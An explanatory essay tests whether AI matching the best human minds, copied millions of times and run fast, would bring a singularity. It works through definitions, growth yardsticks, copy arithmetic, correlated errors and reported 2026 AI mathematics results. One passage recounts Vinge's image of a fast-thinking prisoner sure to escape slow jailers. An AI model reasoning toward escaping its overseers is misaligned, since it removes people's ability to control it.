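# Would Genius-Level AI Alone Bring About a Singularity?

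## What the argument claims and what would count as a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence speeds up technical progress so much that human life changes beyond recognition. Most people who use the term have in mind machines far cleverer than any person. A more modest argument assumes that AI becomes as clever as the greatest human minds but no cleverer. Because this AI would be software, its owners could run a million copies of it, each thinking faster than a brain can. People who find the argument convincing hold that this alone would change the world at least as much as the move from farming to industry did, and within years or a few decades.

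Critics reply that genius has never been enough, because great scientists also needed drive, luck, colleagues who would listen, working equipment, and somebody to do a lot of slow, dull work. An AI that matches them in brilliance may have none of these. Who is right depends mostly on facts about science and the economy, but partly on what people mean by "singularity" and "intelligence". Writers differ widely in how they use both words, so the definitions have to come first.

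### Four meanings of "singularity"

The statistician I. J. Good described the best-known mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design better machines than people can, those would design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

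In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) takes Good's feedback loop as the core sense of the word. This falls between a looser sense, ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. To illustrate the strict sense, suppose AI designers double the speed of their own hardware every two years of their working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The next takes one, because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Chalmers grants that physics would stop this at some point, but the interesting versions of the argument don't require infinite speed or intelligence.

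Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, cared more about what people could know beforehand. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Forecasting fails there because the minds driving events are more capable than the minds doing the forecasting. He stated that superhuman intellect is the essence of the singularity, and that without it we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, argued that the rise of farming and industry differed in kind from a singularity because humans remained the most intelligent participants. By this definition, a world whose machines were no better than the best humans would not have reached a singularity, however rich it became.

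The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil treats the singularity as part of a long acceleration in technology. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) divides ideas about the singularity into schools, including one he calls Accelerating Change, which the discussion site LessWrong associates with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster 500 years ago than 5,000 years ago, so people who extrapolate from their own lifetimes expect too little. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) reports that Kurzweil expects human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence around 2045, but a smooth curve of accelerating change has no obvious point at which the singularity begins.

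The economist Robin Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a jump in the growth rate of the whole economy, which anyone with the data could check. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) found that a combination of three steady exponential "modes" fits estimates of world output over two million years well. The estimates for the earlier periods come largely from population figures. Ten years later he gave a plainer account in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

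| Era | Doubling time, IEEE Spectrum | Doubling time, preferred model in Hanson | Speed-up on the era before, IEEE Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 6.3 years | about 60 times |
| The next era, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 60 to 250 times |

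The two figures for industry differ because in Hanson's preferred model the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode only around 2020, so the 15-year doubling time that economists observe blends farming and industrial growth. The "week to a month" estimate seems to rest on the 6.3-year figure. A speed-up of 60 to 250 times from 15 years gives a doubling time between three weeks and three months.

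This is a weak basis for a forecast because it extrapolates from only a couple of jumps. If industry had lasted only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it put the arrival of the industrial mode at 2060 instead of 2020, and it gave a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, when the true rise was 37-fold. In revising the paper, Hanson (2000) claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and he later complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine had made his opening bolder than his draft. An analysis for the foundation Open Philanthropy finds that, on average, the world economy has doubled faster as it has grown larger, which suggests one long acceleration more than a series of separate jumps.

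Still, the series is useful because it quantifies "as big as the Industrial Revolution". The other three meanings have no comparable measure.

### Same facts, different word

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity had arrived or was near. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was in its "foothills". In July Sam Altman of OpenAI said that we are in it, and Elon Musk agreed. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the IMF's annual meetings that "the singularity is here".

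Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, concludes that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years. He points to AI systems that supplied core insights for long-standing mathematical problems, and to others that design viruses and run laboratory equipment. He quotes Vinge, but his claim is closer to Kurzweil's. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, had already considered the other definitions that summer. He concluded that we are not there because people can still switch the systems off, have not merged with machines, and can still see some way ahead, and because no machine far surpasses every human at everything.

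Clark and Marcus probably disagree about how good current AI is, but two people could accept every result on Clark's list and the same forecast for next year's growth, and still disagree about whether to call this a singularity. One might be asking whether science has begun to speed up, and the other whether Good's machine exists. Marcus seems right that none of the executives had defined the term. Altman came closest in a June 2025 essay that Shivam quotes, in which he described a "larval version" of self-improvement and said this was not the same as an AI autonomously rewriting its own code.

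### Two yardsticks

Measurable criteria avoid some of these problems. This report calls a change *singularity-scale* if the pace of technology and growth rises at least as much as it did from the farming era to the industrial era, and the rise takes years or a few decades.

Growth counts as "explosive" here if world output rises by 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. It took about 15 years to double on Hanson's figures, and 19 years (2000 to 2019) on Open Philanthropy's, so one year of explosive growth would equal roughly six or seven years of ordinary growth.

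A threshold of 30% annual growth is low if the increase is measured as a ratio. Growth sped up sixty-fold in the move from farming to industry, and a second sixty-fold increase would have the world economy doubling every three months. In percentage points, however, the threshold is high. Farming economies grew by less than 0.1% a year and industrial ones by about 5%, so a move to 30% would be several times larger than the move from farming to industry. Neither measure is obviously correct, but the 30% threshold is the fair one to use against the argument, because if a million geniuses can't get the economy to grow by 30% a year, they can't double it every three months.

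Clark's lecture shows why the choice of threshold matters. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he presented an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of roughly 9% a year, more than twice the rate of world output growth in the first two decades of the century but less than a third of the threshold.

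The other measure is how many years of progress at the old pace fit into one year. If researchers do in twelve months what would have taken them ten years, the ratio is ten. By analogy with growth, a ratio of six or seven is about the least that could count, and sixty would match the arrival of industry. Vinge reasoned similarly in 2010. He compared the coming era to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, and suggested that decades might now bring as much variety as those millions of years did. Progress has no agreed unit, however, so any such ratio is partly a judgement.

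Both measures are worth keeping because a field can advance rapidly while the economy around it barely changes. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 1* gives the example of a workshop with computer-controlled lathes. The price of the computer halves every year, but the owner hardly notices because the lathe, the floor space and the power cost as much as before.

### How clever is "genius-level"?

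Chalmers defines three levels of artificial intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers's scale has no separate level for genius-level AI, meaning AI that equals the best human minds at intellectual work in most fields. It falls far above the minimum for AI and just short of AI+. Chalmers did not need a name for it because he was interested in the progression to AI++. The gap between genius-level AI and AI+ matters because Good's loop, as he stated it, starts with a machine that outdoes human designers, and a machine that only equals them would not obviously start it.

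Speed and numbers complicate this. Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, so a mind running a thousand times faster is no more intelligent on his measure. In 1993, Vinge did count a faster human-equivalent mind as superhuman, but called it "weak superhumanity". He distinguished it from strong superhumanity by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living through a thousand years as a dog. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later divided superintelligence into three forms. *Speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *Collective* superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group, while *quality* superintelligence is a mind that thinks better thoughts.

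In Bostrom's classification, a million fast copies of a genius might count as a speed or collective superintelligence even if no copy ever had a thought beyond a human genius. "Genius-level" therefore describes each individual mind. Whether many such minds together amount to something greater is part of the dispute, and a definition can't settle it in advance.

### What "intelligence" and "by itself" cover

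Intelligence can mean the ability to reason, learn and solve problems, or, more broadly, everything a mind contributes to reaching its goals, including persistence and persuasion. Muehlhauser (2012) uses a broad definition, under which intelligence is an agent's capacity to optimize the world efficiently, across many domains, according to its own preferences. This is roughly how well the agent gets what it wants for the resources it uses.

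Either sense is acceptable, but switching from one to the other partway through an argument causes problems. In the broad sense, an AI as intelligent as Einstein also has his stubbornness, so it follows almost trivially that it could do what he did in his circumstances. But a proof of a hard theorem doesn't show that such an AI exists. The proof is good evidence of intelligence in the narrow sense, though the step from intelligence to achievement then needs defending. Reading "genius-level" narrowly keeps the argument testable.

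"By itself" means without help from a better mind. If the great change comes only after genius-level AI has built something much cleverer than a genius, then Good was right and genius-level AI was not enough, though it may have started the process. "By itself" also means without a guaranteed supply of the *other factors*, meaning whatever achievement needs besides narrow intelligence: motivation, luck, influence over people, labour, data, equipment and time. The AI may use the laboratories, factories and people that the world already has, but its advocates can't assume that these will expand to match the number of minds.

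Chalmers's conclusion holds "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include disasters, shortages of resources, active prevention, and disinclination, whether among humans or machines. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. Setting defeaters aside is a reasonable way to isolate one claim about self-improving machines, but they are most of what matters for the present question, which also requires the term to cover obstacles to every kind of achievement, including building new AI.

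### The argument in four premises

With the terms fixed, the argument goes like this:

1. AI reaches genius level.
2. People can copy such an AI in great numbers and run it faster than human thought.
3. The supply of such minds is what mainly limits achievement, or else the other factors come along with them.
4. The resulting rise in pace is singularity-scale.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, dispute premise 1. They deny that humans and machines are progressing along a single scale, since AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. In the same article, Bostrom compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. These are real objections to calling today's systems genius-level, but weaker objections to the claim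 that AI will ever reach that level. A critic of the wider argument can also grant the premise without weakening their own case. Premise 2 follows fairly easily from premise 1 because software is cheap to copy. Hanson guessed that the first machine with a human's mental powers might cost many billions of dollars and the millionth copy a few thousand or less.

The older debate put most of its effort into these early steps. The physicist Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, broke Vinge's story into human-level machines within a century (A), machines that rapidly improve themselves far beyond us (B), and the transformation of the world (C). He then multiplied:

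$$p(C) = p(C|B)\,p(B|A)\,p(A)$$

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put the probability of A, and of B given A, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and that of C given B anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The probability of the singularity is then between 0.2% and just over 70%. He defended his ranges for A and B on the grounds that people know very little about brains and possible bottlenecks, but he gave almost no argument for his range for C given B. A commenter objected that superintelligent machines could find a cure for cancer and would almost certainly change the world, and wanted the low end of that range raised from 0.2 to 0.5. Nielsen found this very plausible and said he wouldn't quibble too much with the result. The change would raise the lowest reasonable probability of the singularity from 0.2% to 0.5%.

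Another commenter suggested that B might be unnecessary, since minds that are software can multiply and run fast without ever becoming cleverer than people. This is the genius-level argument. But in Vinge's story, superintelligence brings about the transformation, and it is easy to believe that minds as far above us as we are above mice would find a way round most obstacles. It is much harder to believe this of a very large number of very bright minds. Without B, premises 3 and 4 have to provide the support it gave.

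Premise 3 rests on what Hanson called one of the pillars of the singularity hypothesis, the belief that intelligence is a "general elixir" able to cure many if not all economic ailments. In support, he noted that about two thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly on wages, so the one permanent shortage in the economy is human time and attention. This supports the premise less than it seems to, because the figure shows a shortage of labour in general rather than of brilliance in particular. Wages go to bricklayers and nurses as well as physicists, and Hanson had in mind machines that take over most human jobs, including dull ones.

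On the other side, the Foresight Institute essay observes that twentieth-century technology could already end poverty, hunger and pandemics, and blames bad government for the places where it hasn't. If so, extra inventors would not have helped much there. The essay also says that the problems technology addressed have historically been the ones that got solved, which supports the elixir view. Chalmers raises a different worry, that a machine's programming ability might rise sharply while its ability to solve scientific or social problems stayed the same. These abilities tend to go together in humans, but nobody has shown that they must in machines.

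The second half of premise 3, that the other factors come along with the minds, needs checking one factor at a time, because the software might well come with persistence but will not come with ten years of follow-up data on a new drug.

Premise 4 can fail even when premise 3 is largely true. In Clark's 9% scenario, for example, AI transforms research and output surges, but the result still falls short of a singularity. The Foresight essay uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain how this might happen. If half of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors will make the whole more than twice as fast. More generally, if a fraction *s* of the work keeps its old pace, the whole can speed up by at most 1/*s*, even if the rest takes no time. The formula is only a rough guide for economies, which are more flexible than programs because people find ways around whatever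 is slow, but it helps quantify the disagreement. For free and instant genius to speed up progress six-fold, the work it cannot speed up must be at most a sixth of the total. To repeat the step from farming to industry, that share must be at most a sixtieth.

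## Copying genius and running it faster

Nobody knows how to reproduce a human genius. A gifted child needs about twenty years of education, then has perhaps forty productive years, and can leave behind notes and students but not a copy of their mind. Everything an AI model has learned is stored in one file of numbers, called its weights, which can be copied. Finding the right numbers is expensive, but the company only has to do it once. After that, each copy needs only some storage and the chips to run it on.

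The company already owns a lot of those chips, because it needed them for training. A common rule of thumb shows how many copies they could run. Training a language model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and producing one token with the finished model takes about 2*N*. In the time that training took, the same chips could therefore produce

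$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

tokens, whatever the size of the model. Suppose training took 100 days and used 15 trillion tokens. The chips could then turn out 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. People speak at about 150 words a minute, which is roughly 3.3 tokens a second, so this would be enough for 1.6 million copies thinking at the pace of speech, or 160,000 thinking ten times faster.

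This is an idealised figure. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train models, and speech is a crude measure of thought. But as the company buys more chips, it can run copies on those too.

### How advocates picture it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He defined the phrase in 2024 and repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In his definition, the model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including giving orders to people and directing experiments, and it can work alone for days or weeks. The resources used to train it can run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the instances can take on unrelated tasks or collaborate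 as people do. Amodei adds that the physical world or slow software may delay them.

Amodei (2024) thought in *Machines of Loving Grace* that such an AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. This tenfold to twentyfold speedup is well above the minimum for a singularity-scale change.

In the 2026 essay, Amodei added an image of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Fortune's headline for Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (2026) attributed this brainpower to "every AI cluster", but the essay doesn't. Amodei presents the 50 million as a supposition, and his definition mentions only "millions". The image also goes beyond genius-level AI, because people much more capable than any Nobel laureate would owe some of their power to higher-quality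 thought.

In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall describes an "epihuman" AI, just above the range of individual humans. He compares it to the ten smartest people you know, without their egos and each duplicated a hundred times, so that a thousand very bright people work on one project. He also compares it to one very bright person with a thousand times as long to do everything. That person would read a book in a second, finish a college course in ten minutes, and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

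The two versions aren't quite interchangeable, though Hall treats them as if they were. If each thought depends on the one before, one person running a thousand times faster can do a thousand days' thinking in one day, but a thousand people can't. But the fast thinker still has only one person's habits and education.

Hall expected epihuman AIs to add noticeably to growth and knowledge, but he thought no single one would "rock the boat to a great degree". He expected drastic change from "hyperhuman" AI, which he pictured as a thousand tightly integrated epihuman AIs. It would outstrip the whole scientific community at any given task and soon improve itself much faster than people could. A thousand times a thousand is a million, so Hall's threshold is about the number of minds in the usual argument. But he also assumed that the million minds would grasp all of science as a unified whole, which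 a million separate copies wouldn't do just by being numerous.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer and former head of Open Philanthropy, made the argument without computers. In *The Duplicator* (2021), he imagined a machine that makes instant copies of people. Societies would copy their most productive members, the copies would have more ideas, the ideas would create more wealth, and the wealth would pay for more copies. He argued that this loop would make the economy grow explosively even though no copy was cleverer than the original.

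The thought experiment is useful because it makes no assumptions about superhuman minds. But it does assume that each copy has a person's hands, ambition and ability to get on with colleagues. A copy of a genius-level AI has only what training put into it, which is intelligence in the narrow sense and perhaps not much more.

In his newsletter, *Import AI 480*, Clark says he thinks "mostly automated synthetic researchers" are already at work. In his lecture to the IMF, he applied the duplicator to himself, saying that there was one of him and that it had taken almost 40 years to get him there. Training even a small group of new researchers takes 10 or 15 years and millions of dollars, but anyone with enough computing capacity can create AI researchers immediately and move them to another field the next day.

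### Ten million years of thought a year

One million copies running at ten times human speed do ten million person-years of thinking in a year. Clark cites a UNESCO estimate of about ten million scientists in the world. By a simple count, the copies would double the world's research effort.

Counting each copy as one human researcher understates the copies' work, because they don't sleep. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time researcher works about 2,000 of them, so the copies' ten million years of continuous thought equal about 44 million years of ordinary work. Adding the ten million humans gives the world 5.4 times as much research time as before. Even if progress rose in proportion to research time, it would fall just short of the minimum of six. It would actually rise by less, because extra researchers bring diminishing returns.

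So a million copies at ten times human speed are too few if each counts as an average scientist. Advocates can answer by raising the numbers. At 100 times human speed, the same million copies would do 440 million working years, and Clark talks of a billion virtual scientists, or ten billion. Advocates can also answer that each copy would be a genius. If a genius is one person in a million, about 8,000 are alive, and most of them probably don't do research. A million copies would then multiply the number of geniuses more than a hundredfold, even without counting their speed or their ability to work without sleep. How much this adds depends on how much more a genius achieves than an ordinary good researcher, and how much of the difference is due to intelligence.

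"Ten times human speed" should mean ten times as fast at the hard parts. AI systems already write far faster than people do, but the best ones think for a long time before they answer. Clark describes Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks in which the situation changes while the model is thinking. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 36% of the tasks with the clock running. When the testers paused the clock while the models thought, those that reason at length passed close to 70% or 80%. The result suggests that models can't yet do their best thinking at their fastest pace, though tasks like buying tickets online are very different from physics.

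### Is a million copies a million geniuses?

A million copies of one model have the same training, whereas a million human geniuses would have grown up in different places, read different books and picked up different prejudices. The copies can get different instructions and problems, and chance makes their answers vary, but if the model has never considered some possibility, asking it again may not help.

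This matters most when the copies pool their judgment. Suppose *n* copies each estimate how well a drug will work. The errors have variance σ² and the errors of any two copies have correlation *r*. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

If the copies were fully independent, *m* of them would bring the variance down to σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent minds to which the copies are equivalent:

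$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never passes it. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies count as about ten.

| Correlation between errors | 100 copies count as | 1,000,000 copies count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent minds, and the first hundred copies supply 9.2 of those. Hall's recipe does better than copying a single person because it starts with ten different people. But if each person's hundred duplicates always agreed, his thousand minds would count as ten at most.

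The formula applies to people too. Experts who went to the same schools and read the same journals also make correlated errors, so a committee of a million professors would be worth far less than its size suggests. The copies are at a disadvantage only if their errors are more correlated than the professors' errors, and research on current models suggests that they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that their mistakes overlap substantially. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that models' ideas overlap too. On open-ended requests, a model tends to repeat itself, and different models give strikingly similar answers. Copies of a single model should be even more alike, although nobody can measure the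 correlation for a genius-level AI yet because none exists.

None of this applies when the copies divide the labour. A million copies can prove a million different lemmas, however alike the copies are. Clark gives a smaller example. A researcher at Resolution, an AI safety start-up, wanted to translate a deep theorem of algebraic geometry into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Working with AI agents, the researcher wrote a 112-page plan divided into very small steps, and a lead agent assigned the work to the others. They produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in about a week, for an estimated $135,000. The agents didn't need to disagree with one another because Lean checked their work.

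Most research falls between these two cases. Researchers divide up the work, but they also have to judge which problems are worth attacking and whether a surprising result is real. Copies that review each other's work will tend to miss the same mistakes. An outside check solves much of this problem where one exists, and so does a reviewer with different blind spots. AI and people may be able to review each other's work in this way. Clark describes TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties, in percent, and insisted that several of the official answers were wrong. The physicists who had supplied those answers rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in multiple cases. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

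### The mathematics of 2026

Genius-level work should appear first in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory and a program like Lean can check it. This may already be happening. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that many mathematicians saw a "phase transition" in what AI models could do. But most of the impressive results came from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about how many problems they had tried or how much they had spent.

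Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) wanted a fairer count in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom maintains a catalogue of the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and in August 2026 it listed 652 as unsolved. Bloom picked 68 that looked especially difficult and interesting. A human solution to any one of them would have been worthy of a high-level journal.

Adamczewski's employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and counted only solutions that passed Lean's checks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, disproving one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proving another in 16 hours for $247. The other four models solved none.

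In looser trials with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five solved problems. The computing for all its attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The successes clustered. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while all 172 attempts at the 63 unsolved problems failed. Some of this clustering occurs because problems differ in difficulty, which would make human attempts cluster too, but it is also what we would expect if copies succeed and fail together.

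The benchmark probably understates how good Astra is at finding proofs, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős conjecture, its proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 open problems as solved by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. The manuscripts were written by a model OpenAI had not released, and they cover 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's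 premium service.

These figures are the best illustration so far of what copying can do. If "result" means one of the 372 groups, the published work took about 1,100 hours of such thinking, or less than seven weeks for one system running continuously. At three hours each, all 4,000 problems would take 12,000 hours, which a thousand copies could finish in 12 hours.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is not many, but a single error could spread in the same way through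 any large body of work whose parts build on each other.

By late November, assessments of the work were still mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without Lean versions. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. But Michael Douglas of Harvard said that the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

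Even a Lean proof doesn't settle every question about a result. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the result as a proof that the equations for the flow of fluids can break down in finite time. Mint reports that the model took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues then showed that the Lean code and the written paper don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had drawn on their data and ideas, which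 the company denies. If the solution relied on their unpublished work, it would be weaker evidence of a machine's own genius.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a proof about waves that would also settle the Kakeya conjecture, a famous question in geometry, in every dimension. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain puzzles. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis, and Inc. Russia reports that the specialists checking the disproof include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate it in 1999. The third is a claim about the foundations of quantum field theory. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

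If most of this survives checking, then AI in 2026 produced hundreds of mathematical results that would each make a human career. The model's reliability is harder to judge. The number of groups on which OpenAI published results was roughly 9% of the number of problems it posed, but some of the unpublished solutions may have been correct but dull. Sutherland wants the company to publish the list of failures, which number in the thousands. Mathematics also rewards fast thinking more than most fields do, because the work doesn't have to wait for anything to grow, cool down or get through a clinical trial.

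### Clark's early singularity

Clark says the singularity is in its early stages. He defines it as the period when science and technology progress faster than humans can make sense of the results. His latest example is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The start-up Physical Superintelligence ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model. On the third day, the system produced a complete proof, which was verified with the proof checker Lean.

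This is a proper definition, and mathematics may already satisfy it. At a meeting at the Royal Society in late October, leading mathematicians complained of papers that are almost impossible for humans to understand. But a field can satisfy the definition either because discoveries speed up or because the write-ups get harder to follow. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems, which may be due as much to the writing as to the pace of discovery. Hall had also pointed out that no individual can follow all of science, which has been true for a very long time.

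Clark's definition also sets no minimum for growth, so he could be right about mathematics even if medicine and the economy kept close to their old pace. His lecture gives reasons to expect such a gap. Even with ten million human scientists, he said, there are too few people to oversee the work and too few laboratories to develop and test new drugs. A billion virtual scientists would leave each human scientist with a hundred to direct, and would not relieve the shortage of laboratories. Clark therefore urged governments to build scientific equipment and robots now, because proposing many more drugs is of little use if clinics can test only a handful.

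## Whether smarter differs from faster

A million fast copies of a genius might do centuries of thinking in a year and still never have a thought beyond a human genius. This matters only if such thoughts exist. If they do, some of the change people expect from AI would require a better kind of mind. Otherwise, a superintelligence's only advantages over genius-level AI would be more speed and more copies, which the owners of genius-level AI can buy.

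### The same curve with new dates

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, Hall, who described the epihuman AI, expects a self-improving AI to resemble the scientific community, only faster. He thinks people who expect runaway self-improvement confuse IQ, which stays fairly constant over a person's life, with the knowledge and sophistication of the scientific community, which grows because each new instrument or method spreads and makes many scientists more productive. Science has sped up since Galileo's day even though the average scientist is probably no brighter, and perhaps slightly less bright because there are so many more of them. Hall expects that adding AI to a graph of knowledge in a purely human future would change the dates but not the shape of the curve.

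He says anyone who disagrees has to believe that humans could write a program that no arrangement of intelligent humans could simulate, however fast they worked. He doesn't think such a program exists, because people with enough pencils and paper can carry out any computation.

Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, reaches a similar view from the theory of computation. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, because it can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. A Turing machine can, because it has unlimited memory to write on. Aaronson says that no machines are as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond the simpler kind, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some do it slowly. He therefore doubts that future AIs would be as incomprehensible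 to us as we are to dogs. Even if they thought ten thousand times faster than we do, he says, we could still follow their history by replaying it in "extreme slow motion".

The physicist David Deutsch calls humans universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can. In the interview *David Deutsch*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that brains differ from other computers only in speed and memory, and that people can add more of both. He also argues in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that if only superhuman minds could understand some part of nature, the world would not be explicable. Believing this, he writes, is little better than believing in the supernatural.

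Hall imagines a robot whose brain consists of 100,000 first-rate human minds running at 100 times human speed. He says it would understand nothing those humans couldn't have understood "given enough centuries", but at that speed the robot gets a century every year. It would reach the same understanding much sooner, which is what a singularity-scale change requires. If Hall is right that nothing lies beyond fast genius, his view supports the genius-level argument.

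### Dogs, idiots and Einstein

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge imagines a dog whose mind has been sped up. Even in a thousand years, the dog presumably wouldn't discover calculus. If some possible mind exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds a dog's, it could presumably make discoveries that a datacenter full of geniuses could not, however many there were and however fast they ran.

Vinge thought speed mattered. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and was confident that the prisoner would find a way out. One of the jailers' days would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to plan. But he thought our best guesses about life after the singularity would come from considering minds of higher quality.

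In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky redraws the scale of intelligence to make room for such minds. In everyday life the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. In Yudkowsky's version, those two are almost at the same point, the chimpanzee and the mouse are some way to the left, and the line continues far to the right. When he showed this at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

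Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky means distance in brain design, and the idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts in the same places. Hofstadter is obviously right if the measure is what they achieved. Yudkowsky extends the line because evolution shaped the brain for hunting and arguing over food, and the ability to do physics was an accident. A brain that needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers is unlikely to be the best thinking machine possible. I think most people would accept that, but the example doesn't help him against Deutsch, because a person can do the multiplication with pencil and paper.

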